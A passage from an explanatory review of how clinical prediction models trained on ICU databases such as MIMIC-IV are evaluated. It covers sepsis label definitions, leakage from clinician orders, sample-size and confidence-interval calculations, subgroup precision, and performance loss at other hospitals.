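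Patients whom only one version of the score classed as septic died in intensive care more often than those whom neither did, so neither version is plainly wrong about them. In three Chinese hospitals, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that updating the score from SOFA to SOFA-2 raised the share of patients classed as having sepsis from 45.5% to 49.0%. Models trained on the old score therefore learned to predict a slightly different outcome from the one hospitals will compute once they adopt SOFA-2.

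### Tests as a sign of worry

Staff test patients more often when they are worried about them. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that, among 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic, those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. A lactate test at three in the morning suggests that somebody suspected a problem, whatever the result. Measurement is informative when the fact or timing of a test predicts the outcome apart from its value. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined this in Boston, covering 272 types of test and 669,452 patients.

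A model can pick up this signal from the gaps in the data. Teams commonly fill a gap with the last known value and add a flag showing whether staff measured the input that hour. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* adds flags for all 52 inputs but warns that they may reflect one hospital's habits. Removing the flags leaves some of the signal, because a value that changes after six constant hours also shows that a new test has come back. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* fills the gaps with a separate model and acknowledges that the prediction model can still partly detect the testing pattern.

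Excluding patients with missing test results can also make a cohort unrepresentative. The study with 34,899 sepsis cases included only patients who had results for certain tests, such as albumin, a blood protein. If doctors mainly order albumin for sicker patients, the study's patients will be sicker on average than the unit's patients as a whole.

Orders placed before the prediction satisfy the timing rule but, like a do-not-resuscitate order, may give staff no new information. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data generated by clinicians' actions. They argue that a model helps clinicians only if it adds insight beyond predicting their likely next step.

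### An early alert that comes too late

Suppose a patient in intensive care starts to look worse. A doctor takes cultures at hour 6 and starts antibiotics at hour 7. A model issues an alert at hour 7, and at hour 8 the SOFA score has risen by two points.

| Rule for onset | Onset | Alert at hour 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Organ score rises | Hour 8 | One hour early |
| Staff suspect infection | Hour 6 | One hour late |
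| Whichever comes first | Hour 6 | One hour late |

Under the first rule, the model's alert counts as an early warning. At the bedside it is of no use, because the doctor has already started the treatment it was supposed to prompt. The alert may even have been triggered by the doctor's culture order, which was in the record an hour earlier.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for the Epic sepsis model, a commercial score that many US hospitals use. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis under a combination of the CDC and federal definitions. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate as a sign that staff had recognised the illness. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order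 came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They then took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in time.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model's positive predictive value is 5%, the same as a hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

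This doesn't prove that the model merely copied the doctors, because less information was available earlier in the stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it relied on orders to some extent, but both models struggled to predict sepsis that early. A lactate order, the first sign of treatment in 47% of cases, is weak evidence that a doctor had recognised sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs of treatment, the AUROC was still poor, at 0.55.

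Clinicians may also act well before the Sepsis-3 onset. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before that onset, so a model that perfectly predicted it six hours ahead would still be an hour behind them. But eight cases is a small sample, and people answering a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than they would while caring for patients.

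### One model, several scores

Researchers also have to decide which predictions to count. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV to estimate, every hour, the risk of sepsis in the next six hours, and scored the model in three ways. Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one prediction per patient, made six hours before onset. Peak-score evaluation uses each patient's highest prediction. Continuous evaluation uses every hourly prediction and treats only those in the six hours before onset as positive.

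Patients without sepsis have no onset, so researchers must choose where their records end. They can use all the data up to discharge or seven days, or assign each of these patients the onset time of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis, which is called onset matching. On held-out MIMIC-IV patients, matching lowered the AUROC by 0.14 for fixed-horizon evaluation and by 0.06 for continuous evaluation. Patients about to leave are usually stable, so a model can easily rank them as low risk, and matching removes many of those hours. When patients were evaluated by their peak scores, matching raised the AUROC by 0.04, because a longer stay gives a patient without sepsis more chances to reach a high score by chance.

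This last effect may explain part of the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found. They used peak scores and don't describe any matching. Half of their patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours.

The 2026 study favours continuous evaluation without matching because staff monitor patients until they leave. This method gave an AUROC of 0.84 on MIMIC-IV and is the closest of the three to how an alarm would run. But some of the 0.84 comes from recognising patients who are nearly ready to leave, which staff can do unaided. All three methods also count predictions made after antibiotics have started but before onset, so none of them answers the question that Kamran and colleagues asked.

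At a threshold that catches 80% of sepsis onsets, and with a four-hour pause after each alarm, each patient without sepsis sets off an average of 0.06 alarms an hour. A unit with 20 such patients would have about 29 false alarms a day.

The same model had an AUROC of only 0.67 on data from eight intensive care units in Berlin, but sepsis was also defined differently there. The Berlin data lacked cultures, so the team inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics, a rule that would have excluded about a quarter of the MIMIC-IV sepsis cases. The drop therefore reflects both a new population and a new definition. The team also tested the model at up to 100 hours before onset, when there should be little sign of sepsis. At long horizons its AUROC fell towards 0.5 in Berlin but stayed higher on MIMIC-IV, which suggests that the model partly recognises generally sick patients, or patterns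 particular to the Boston hospital.

### Wrong labels are not leakage

Even a model with no leakage in its inputs can learn to predict the wrong thing if the outcome is labelled wrongly. For example, a patient recovering from heart surgery may receive routine antibiotics, a ventilator and drugs to support blood pressure. If staff also take a culture, the rule may count this as sepsis. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* excluded the cardiothoracic surgical unit for this reason. The rule can also miss patients. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* notes that the release of MIMIC-III it used under-reported negative cultures, so some patients whom doctors suspected of infection would not count as suspected cases.

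A team can trace a faulty input to its source and remove it, but it can find a wrong label only by comparing it with a more reliable source, such as a clinician's review of the chart. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* made this comparison for billing codes. Thirty-day mortality was 15.5% among patients whose charts met Sepsis-3 and 29.1% among those with one group of sepsis codes, which suggests that those codes mainly identify the sicker patients.

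Chart review helps least with the patients for whom an alert would be most useful, those whose sepsis the staff missed. The usual Sepsis-3 rule can't label a patient as a case if nobody took cultures or treated the patient for infection, so an evaluation counts a correct alert for such a patient as a false alarm. A reviewer may identify some of these patients, but only if the staff took enough measurements to show the illness.

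### Death as a firmer outcome

Researchers can predict death instead, which needs no rule about cultures and organ scores. Death is a much firmer label than sepsis, but they still have to choose where and by when it counts. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of patients with sepsis, which counted deaths in intensive care, in the hospital, within 28 or 30 days, or over longer periods. These choices change the death rate. Among patients who were septic under both SOFA versions, Zhu and colleagues found that 15.6% died in intensive care, and that 20.8% of those in the two US datasets died in the hospital. The Amsterdam data don't include hospital deaths, so a team can't test a hospital-mortality model there without changing the outcome it predicts.

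Hospital mortality also misses deaths after discharge. A patient who goes to a hospice and dies two days later counts as a survivor. MIMIC-IV includes death dates up to a year after discharge, so researchers can use 28-day mortality instead, but this still misses deaths that neither the hospital nor the state recorded. Missing deaths are unlikely to be random. In *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses*, a study of lung cancer records, 39% of the patients whose deaths were missing had their last recorded activity within a month of dying. In the data, such a patient looks like one who recovered and stopped needing care.

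Withdrawal of treatment is a harder problem because complete records would not solve it. Suppose two patients have the same severe brain injury. One family agrees to stop the ventilator on day 4, and the patient dies. The other asks for more time, and the patient is still alive on day 40, severely disabled. Both labels for 28-day mortality are accurate, but they differ because the families made different decisions. A model trained on many such patients partly learns when doctors and families at one hospital tend to stop treatment. If staff consulted the model when deciding whether to stop, a high predicted risk could contribute to a death that seems to confirm the prediction. Researchers could exclude patients with a dated order to limit treatment, but many of them would have died anyway, so the model would learn from a group with too few deaths.

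## What small patient cohorts can establish

Even with legitimate inputs and a reliable outcome, a model can score well by luck, because every score comes from a limited number of patients. MIMIC-IV is large, but most studies use a small part of it and test on an even smaller part. The precision of a score depends mainly on how many of the tested patients had the outcome. Testing more patients gives a more precise score for the hospital they came from, but it doesn't show how much the score would change at another hospital.

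### How a large database becomes a small cohort

Suppose a team wants to predict death among intensive-care patients with one disease, using blood results and a chest X-ray. MIMIC-IV has 65,366 intensive-care patients. If 5% have the disease, 3,268 remain. If 60% of those have all the necessary blood results, 1,961 remain, and if a quarter of those have a linked X-ray, 490 remain. The team trains on four fifths of them and tests on the other 98. If one in ten patients dies, the test set contains about ten deaths. The proportions are invented for illustration, but studies routinely filter and split data in these ways.

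Missing data alone can shrink a cohort drastically. In *COMBIO*, Meirman, Rokach and colleagues (2026) used 434,542 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV to build and test simple formulas that predict death from blood results. They set aside 30% of the admissions, about 130,000, for testing. To compare several risk scores fairly, they then kept only admissions with every result that any of the scores required, which left 28,988 admissions and 1,891 deaths. This test group was still large, but it represented a different population. In it, 6.5% died, compared with 2.4% of all admissions, probably because staff order more tests for sicker patients. A version of the formula limited to common tests covered 92% of admissions.

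Other studies end up with far fewer patients. One audit of language models started with 264,058 admissions and ended with 460 test cases.

### Why the number of deaths matters most

The standard error of a score is the typical size of the error that comes from testing one particular sample of patients and not another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. They wrote it for radiologists who wanted to know how many scans a study needed. For a model that predicts death, with an AUROC of A tested on D patients who died and S who survived, it is:

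standard error = √( [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (D × S) )

Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen patients who died both score higher than a randomly chosen survivor, and Q₂ is the chance that one patient who died scores higher than two survivors. Researchers usually approximate them as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 100 patients, 10 of whom died, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 9 × 0.0267 = 0.24 and 89 × 0.0711 = 6.33, which add up to 6.73. Dividing by 10 × 90 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.086. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.63 to 0.97. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The model could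 therefore be barely useful or close to perfect.

| Patients tested | Deaths | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.086 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.085 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.027 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Adding 900 survivors to the first test barely changes the standard error. When deaths are rare, the last term in the brackets dominates, and the number of survivors in that term cancels with the number of survivors in the denominator. The standard error is then roughly 0.27 divided by the square root of the number of deaths, so halving it takes four times as many deaths. A test of 200 patients with 100 deaths is much more precise than a test of 1,000 patients with 10.

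Small cohorts also give imprecise estimates of calibration. The simplest check divides the number of observed deaths by the number the model predicted. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is √((1 − p) / D), where p is the proportion of patients who died and D is the number of observed deaths. With 10 deaths in 100 patients, the standard error is √(0.9 / 10) = 0.30, and dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.30) = 1.80 gives its 95% interval. If the model predicted 10 deaths, the ratio is 1 and the interval is 0.56 to 1.80, so the model's risks could be, on average, almost twice as high as they should be or little more than half as high. With 100 deaths in 1,000 patients and a ratio of 1, the interval is 0.83 to 1.20.

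Testing an alert takes even more patients, because its sensitivity is calculated only from those who had the outcome. If an alert has a sensitivity of 0.80 on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom had the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity is about 0.66 to 0.94. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest aiming for an interval no wider than 0.10. By their formula, a team needs 246 patients with the outcome to estimate a sensitivity of 0.80 that precisely. If 3% of patients have the outcome, the team has to test the alert on about 8,200 patients.

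### How many patients a test needs

For years the usual advice was to test a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve, which plots observed rates against predicted risks. Riley, Snell and colleagues regard these rules as only a starting point in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024), because the precision of performance estimates also depends on the model and how widely its predictions are spread.

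A single test on 100 patients can easily make a perfectly calibrated model look badly wrong. One study simulated 100 such tests of a model that predicts whether patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate, drawing outcomes so that the model's risks were exactly right. The calibration curves still varied widely. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the observed rate of deterioration ranged from about 0 to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

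An alternative to the old rule of 100 events is to calculate the number of patients needed for each of four measures and use the largest. These are the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, the calibration slope, the AUROC and the net benefit. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Net benefit counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, weighted by how much harm a false alert does. For a covid-19 model, where 43% of patients deteriorated, estimating the AUROC required 347 patients, the observed-to-expected ratio 423 and the calibration slope 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The old rule would have required only 233 patients. With that many, simulated calibration curves differed by 0.20 to 0.25 at most levels of risk, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 with 949. So a test large enough for the AUROC, the measure most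 papers report, can be much too small for calibration.

Users of MIMIC-IV can't recruit more patients, but they can use the same formulas to calculate how precise their estimates will be with the patients available. Riley and colleagues recommend doing this before obtaining an existing dataset. In the invented example above, the team would have learned before training a model that ten deaths were too few to answer the question.

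Sample size formulas require a guess at how well the model will perform. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) replaces the single guess with a range, so a team can choose a sample size that has, say, a 90% chance of giving precise enough estimates.

Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size when externally validating*, gave a formula that directly calculates the sample size needed to estimate an AUROC. Riley and colleagues had thought this impossible and used a computer search. For an AUROC of 0.80 and a confidence interval 0.10 wide, a test needs 302 patients if half have the outcome, and 4,252 if 1.8% do, about 77 of whom would have the outcome. The calculation uses Newcombe's standard error, which replaces both group sizes in the square brackets of Hanley and McNeil's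 formula with half the total. Hanley and McNeil's version would require about 110 patients with the outcome, over 40% more.

### Too few deaths to build a model

Small cohorts also harm model development, because a model trained on few deaths and many inputs overfits. If a team tries 50 inputs that have nothing to do with death, on average two or three will appear related to it by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A model that relies on them makes predictions that are too extreme for new patients, which researchers usually detect as a calibration slope below 1.

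*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of blood clots in the leg, calculated the minimum sample size for a regression with six inputs, an expected AUROC of 0.81 and an outcome in 18% of patients. The minimum was 266 patients with 48 events, or about eight events per input. At that ratio, the invented cohort above, with about 39 deaths in its training group, could support five inputs. The sepsis model with 52 inputs would need about 415 cases, which MIMIC-IV easily supplies. Flexible methods such as neural networks probably need more cases per input than regression does.

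Few teams make this calculation. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* reviewed 119 studies published in July 2020, and only nine justified their sample size. Of the 94 for which the reviewers could calculate a minimum, 73% fell short, and the median study was 75 events short. These studies covered all of medicine and are six years old, so the share among recent MIMIC-IV studies may differ.

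Meeting the minimum sample size does not guarantee a stable model. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that the usual formulas aim for good calibration on average, so a particular dataset of the recommended size can still produce a poor model. The study of blood clots found that models with similar overall performance can give very different predictions for the same person. This matters more to a doctor using the predicted risk for one patient than to a researcher comparing AUROCs.

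Tabular foundation models need little training on a new cohort because developers pretrain them on many other tables, but this does not ensure that their risk predictions are calibrated. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) bases this conclusion on simulations where the true risks were known.

The newest approach to validation combines the uncertainty from development with the uncertainty from testing. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, treat the published model as one of many the same team might have produced from a different sample of patients. They draw thousands of alternative versions that fit the development data about as well, and score each on the test patients. The variation in scores between versions measures the uncertainty due to the model, which they add to the ordinary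 sampling error of the test.

Their example model predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed it on 1,231 patients with 99 deaths and tested it on 1,717 patients with 95 deaths, so both groups nearly met the old rule.

| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval including model uncertainty | Share of variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.780 | 0.732 to 0.828 | 0.718 to 0.842 | 36% |
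| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.906 to 1.34 | 0.666 to 1.58 | 78% |

A larger test set would do a lot for the AUROC but little for the calibration slope, which needs a better-supported model.

Whether to use the wider interval depends on the decision. A hospital about to install a fixed set of coefficients needs to know how those coefficients perform, and the usual interval is suited to that. Sadatsafavi and colleagues accept this, but argue that a committee writing national guidelines should also consider the strength of the evidence behind the model, because developers often revise popular models and the next version may perform differently. Both intervals cover only the chance involved in sampling patients, not differences between hospitals.

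### Subgroups and the 100-patient demonstration

A test set can be large enough overall but too small to evaluate the groups within it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients and 100 deaths, and one ethnic group makes up 8% of the patients. That group would contribute about eight deaths, and an AUROC of 0.80 within it would have a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.99. A team could therefore report that the model works equally well for every group without having enough data to know.

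MIMIC-IV's demonstration subset is an extreme case, with 100 patients. Anyone can download it without the training course and agreement that the full database requires. Farooq's *stratum-eval* (2026) used it to demonstrate a method for reporting how a model performs across groups. The model estimated sepsis risk from eight inputs. It was trained on 105 of the patients' 140 intensive-care stays and tested on the other 35.

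| Test group | Stays | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35 | 0.905 | 0.790 to 0.981 |
| Men | 17 | 0.829 | 0.569 to 1.000 |
| Women | 18 | 0.961 | 0.833 to 1.000 |

The model missed sepsis in three of the seven men who had it and in one of the seven women. Farooq had set a limit of 15% for missed cases, so the men's 43% counts as a violation, but two more correct alerts would have brought it under the limit. The exact 95% confidence interval for three out of seven runs from about 10% to 82%, so these data can't show whether the model's true miss rate for men exceeds the limit. Farooq also split the test into four periods of eight or nine stays. The AUROC was 1.000 in the first two periods and 0.714 in the last, and Farooq attributed the perfect scores to the tiny samples.

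Farooq is open about these limits, calling the study a proof of concept, marking every group defined by both sex and period as underpowered, and withholding those groups' estimates. That is good practice, and the method the study demonstrates does not depend on the model performing well. But a reader who takes away only "AUROC 0.905 on MIMIC-IV" would be badly misled.

The number also has faults that its confidence interval doesn't reflect, because the interval measures only sampling error. Farooq's code counts a stay as sepsis if the patient received a broad-spectrum antibiotic and had either a raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, or a reduced consciousness score in the first 24 hours. Those same creatinine and consciousness measurements are among the model's eight inputs, so the model can reconstruct half of the label. The code also splits the data by stay, not by patient. With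 100,000 patients, the interval would be very narrow, but these faults would still make the number wrong.

Repeated stays also affect the interval, because two stays by one person provide less information than stays by two people. Meirman and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every admission as separate when calculating their intervals, which may therefore be too narrow.

### More patients or more hospitals

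Testing more patients reduces sampling error but not the variation between hospitals, which reflects real differences in who the patients are, how staff treat them and what they record. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* makes this point about its intervals, which come from resampling patients and therefore understate the uncertainty about a new hospital.

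Suppose a model's true AUROC, the score it would have with unlimited patients, varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. A team tests the model at one hospital, and another hospital wants to use it. The two hospitals' true scores vary independently, so their variances add, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07. In 95% of cases, the second hospital's true score would be within about 0.14 of the first's. Testing more patients at the first hospital would not reduce this difference.

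Two hypothetical studies evaluate a model with an average AUROC of 0.80, where one in ten patients dies. One tests it on 100,000 patients at a single hospital, and the other on 500 patients at each of twenty hospitals.

| | One hospital, 100,000 patients | Twenty hospitals, 500 patients each |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the score at each hospital | 0.003 | 0.039 |
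| Standard error of the average across all hospitals | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Standard deviation of the error when predicting the next hospital's score | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The single-hospital study would have a narrow interval, about 0.795 to 0.805. But as an estimate of how well the model works in hospitals generally, it is less than a third as precise as the twenty-hospital study, which has a tenth of the patients. The twenty-hospital study also lets the team measure how much hospitals vary, which no single-hospital study can do. Because hospitals do vary, the team still can't use it to predict the next hospital's score to better than 0.05. The single-hospital study is much better for estimating how well the model works at the hospital that supplied the 100,000 patients.

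The 0.05 is an assumption, and the measured values may be smaller. Meirman and colleagues tested their mortality formula in eICU at 112 hospitals, each with at least 25 deaths. The median AUROC was 0.703, and half the hospitals fell between 0.674 and 0.725. They attributed 55% of the variation to real differences rather than sampling error, which implies a true standard deviation of roughly 0.03. *Saga* (2026), which describes a model of cancer patients, reports a standard deviation of 0.021 between centres. If the true standard deviation is 0.03, the difference in AUROC between two hospitals would have a standard deviation of about 0.04.

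These lower figures may be too optimistic for a model developed on MIMIC-IV. Meirman and colleagues' formula uses four blood tests, which hospitals measure in much the same way, whereas larger models also learn local practices. The hospitals in eICU are all in the US and share one data format. Some measured drops at other hospitals are much larger than 0.04, though the sepsis model's drop in Berlin was partly due to a different definition of sepsis.

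### Many teams, one set of patients

Repeated studies of MIMIC-IV provide less independent evidence than studies at different hospitals would. Mazza and colleagues reviewed 75 studies of sepsis outcomes, of which 69 used some version of MIMIC and 26 used eICU, often to check a model developed on MIMIC. The reviewers warn that the performance estimates therefore have limited independence. If twenty teams each test a model on 500 patients from MIMIC-IV, all the results come from one hospital, and some patients will be included in more than one study.

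The best published score is also likely to be too high. Suppose fifty teams build equally good models with a true AUROC of 0.80, and each tests on a different group of patients with 100 deaths, so the standard error is 0.027. The highest of the fifty scores will be about 0.86 on average, purely by luck. If all fifty test on the same patients, their scores will differ less, because the models tend to misrank the same people. But if those patients happen to be easy to rank, every score will be too high, and averaging the scores won't correct the error.

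MIMIC-IV has no standard public held-out test set, so each team draws its own, and one team's test patients are another's training patients. Researchers also reuse inputs and methods that scored well in each other's papers, so the held-out patients have influenced a model's design before its team sets them aside. It is hard to estimate how much this inflates the scores, since nobody counts unpublished attempts.

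Testing several models on the same patients can rank the models more reliably than it can measure the performance of any one of them, because much of the chance variation in the sample affects all the models alike and cancels out in a comparison. The ranking still holds only for the hospital that supplied the patients.

MIMIC-IV's makers have set aside 5% of its patients as an internal test set. According to the changelog, version 2.1, released in November 2022, removed these 15,748 patients, with their 23,093 hospital admissions and 3,762 intensive-care stays, and future releases will also leave them out. Outside teams can't tune a model to records they have never seen, so a score on these patients would avoid most of the problems above.

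The withheld patients are not entirely unseen, however, because version 2.0, released five months earlier, included them. Version 2.2, released in January 2023, changed which patients the team withholds, so the newly withheld patients had been in the public data until then. Anyone who kept an older copy has their records.

The withheld set is also large enough to give precise estimates only for common outcomes. If one in ten of the 3,762 stays ends in death, there are about 376 deaths, and an AUROC of 0.80 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.83. For a disease that affects 5% of stays, the same death rate gives about 19 deaths, and the interval widens to 0.68 to 0.92. Because the patients come from the same Boston hospital, the withheld set can reveal overfitting to the public data but not how the model would perform elsewhere.

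### What small studies are good for

Studies without hundreds of deaths can still be useful, for example in planning the final test of a model. The sample-size formulas depend on how the model's predictions are spread in the population where the team will test it. When nobody knows this, Riley and colleagues suggest a pilot study, and the team can include the pilot's patients in the final test.

Small samples can also show whether the data are usable. If 40 of 100 patients have no lactate result, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough for a team to conclude that its model can't depend on lactate. Running the whole analysis on a few patients exposes errors in the code, and the demonstration subset suits this because a team can use it before getting access to the full database.

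A small test can refute a strong claim, even though it can't confirm one. Suppose a developer reports an AUROC of 0.90, but a hospital gets 0.60 when it tries the model on 100 of its own patients, 10 of whom die. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.41 to 0.79, which excludes 0.90. The hospital has good reason to stop and find out why its result is lower, though it still doesn't know whether the model is mediocre or useless.

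For a rare disease, a small study may be the best evidence available because no larger cohort exists. Its most useful contribution is often its data and code, which let other hospitals run the same analysis on their own few patients and combine the results.

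## Performance in other hospitals and later years

Even a precise score on MIMIC-IV measures a model's performance only on patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. A hospital considering the model needs to know its generalisability, or how well it performs on patients from other places and later years. Models tend to do worse on such patients because their data differ from the data used to develop the model, a problem called dataset shift. The typical loss of AUROC is modest, but some models lose most of their ability to rank patients by risk, and others still rank patients well but give inaccurate risk estimates at the new hospital.

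### Four kinds of shift

Fernández-Narro (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, treats dataset shift as a difference between training and test data in P(x, y), the joint probability of a patient's inputs x and outcome y. Factorising it shows what can change:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) describes the mix of patients, P(y) is the outcome rate, and P(y | x) is the risk for a patient with given inputs. Hospitals also record the same facts in different ways, which changes the inputs even when the patients are alike.

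The mix of patients varies widely between hospitals. In MIMIC-IV, 65% of intensive-care stays are medical, while in AmsterdamUMCdb 72% are surgical, according to Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*. A model trained on MIMIC-IV has relatively few examples of patients recovering from operations, so its AUROC could fall in Amsterdam. The AUROC could also rise or fall because some groups of patients are easier to rank than others.

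Outcome rates vary too. In the same study, 15.8% of the Amsterdam patients died in intensive care, compared with 5.5% of those in eICU. Suppose that this is the only difference, so that the patients who die look alike in both places and so do the survivors. A risk from one place then converts to the other as follows:

new odds = old odds × [new rate / (1 − new rate)] ÷ [old rate / (1 − old rate)]

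If a model trained in Amsterdam predicts a 30% risk for a patient, the odds are 0.43. Multiplying by 0.058 / 0.188 gives odds of 0.13, or a risk of 12%. Without this correction, the model would overstate the patient's risk by a factor of 2.5. The correction would not change the model's ranking of patients, and so would not change its AUROC.

A model's alerts can also become less reliable when fewer patients have the outcome it predicts. *Early prediction of hemodynamic interventions in the intensive care unit* (2021) tested a model that predicts the need for drugs to support blood pressure. On MIMIC-III, where 37.8% of the patients received these drugs, the AUROC was 0.90 and the positive predictive value was 0.79. After patients were dropped at random to bring the rate down to 11%, as in the training data, the AUROC was still 0.90 but the positive predictive value was 0.61.

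A change in the relation between inputs and outcome does more harm, because it can reverse a model's ranking of patients. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston, with the records of a university hospital in Dresden. In Boston, patients with higher albumin levels were less likely to die, as the medical literature suggests. Models trained on the Dresden data learned the opposite, although albumin levels had a similar distribution in both places. Bohlen and colleagues suspect confounding peculiar to one dataset. For example, staff at the two hospitals may test different sorts of patients, since the albumin result was missing for 73% of stays in Boston and 29% in Dresden.

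The same comparison also shows how recording practices differ. The recorded share of oxygen in the air patients breathed averaged 55% in MIMIC-IV and 31% in Dresden. This is likely because Dresden staff enter 21%, the figure for ordinary air, for patients who are not on a ventilator, whereas the field was empty for 46% of stays in MIMIC-IV. A low value raised the predicted risk of death in the MIMIC-IV model but lowered it in the Dresden model.

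### How much models lose on average

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies published up to December 2023 on machine-learning models that warn of deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a geographically separate hospital, though the proportion rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% at the end of the period. It doesn't seem to have changed much since then in research on sepsis mortality, where a 2026 review, *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, found external validation in 18 studies (21%).

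Among the validated models in the larger review, AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital than in the internal test (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). The loss exceeded 0.05 in 49.5% of cases. At the extremes, one model lost 0.391 and another gained 0.140. The reviewers' method gives little weight to such results, so 0.037 is better read as a typical loss than as a plain average. A loss of that size would lower a model's AUROC from 0.84, the median that Kallout and colleagues found, to about 0.80, removing roughly a ninth of its advantage over guessing.

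Mortality models lost as much performance as the others. Death is easier to define consistently than sepsis, so if mismatched outcome definitions were the main cause of the drop, mortality models should have transferred better.

The average drop of 0.037 may be too low an estimate. Teams that run an external test may have designed their models with other hospitals in mind, and AUROC can miss a serious loss of usefulness. In a 2019 PhysioNet sepsis competition, AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a custom score that rewarded timely alerts, the models did worse there than making no predictions at all. However, the reviewers recorded whichever algorithm had done best in each study's internal test. The best score is partly luck, so some of the drop would have occurred even with new patients from the same hospital.

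The choice of datasets limits the result more than either of these. Of the 84 validated studies, 70 (83.3%) used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other database. The 0.037 figure therefore mostly describes models trained or tested on these two American databases.

### Swapping models between datasets

Rockenschaub and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in 2023. They put MIMIC-IV, eICU, AmsterdamUMCdb and the Swiss HiRID data into one format, for a total of 311,400 stays. They then trained neural networks on each dataset to predict death in intensive care, acute kidney injury and sepsis, and tested each network on the other three datasets.

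The worst loss was 0.21, for a kidney-injury model trained in Amsterdam and tested on eICU. Models trained on either American dataset transferred better, especially to the other American dataset. This affects the review's average, because testing a MIMIC-trained model on eICU is the most common kind of external validation and one of the easiest.

They then trained models on three datasets pooled together and tested them on the fourth.

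| Outcome and test dataset | AUROC when trained on the same dataset | AUROC when trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Death, HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Kidney injury, AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury, HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 |

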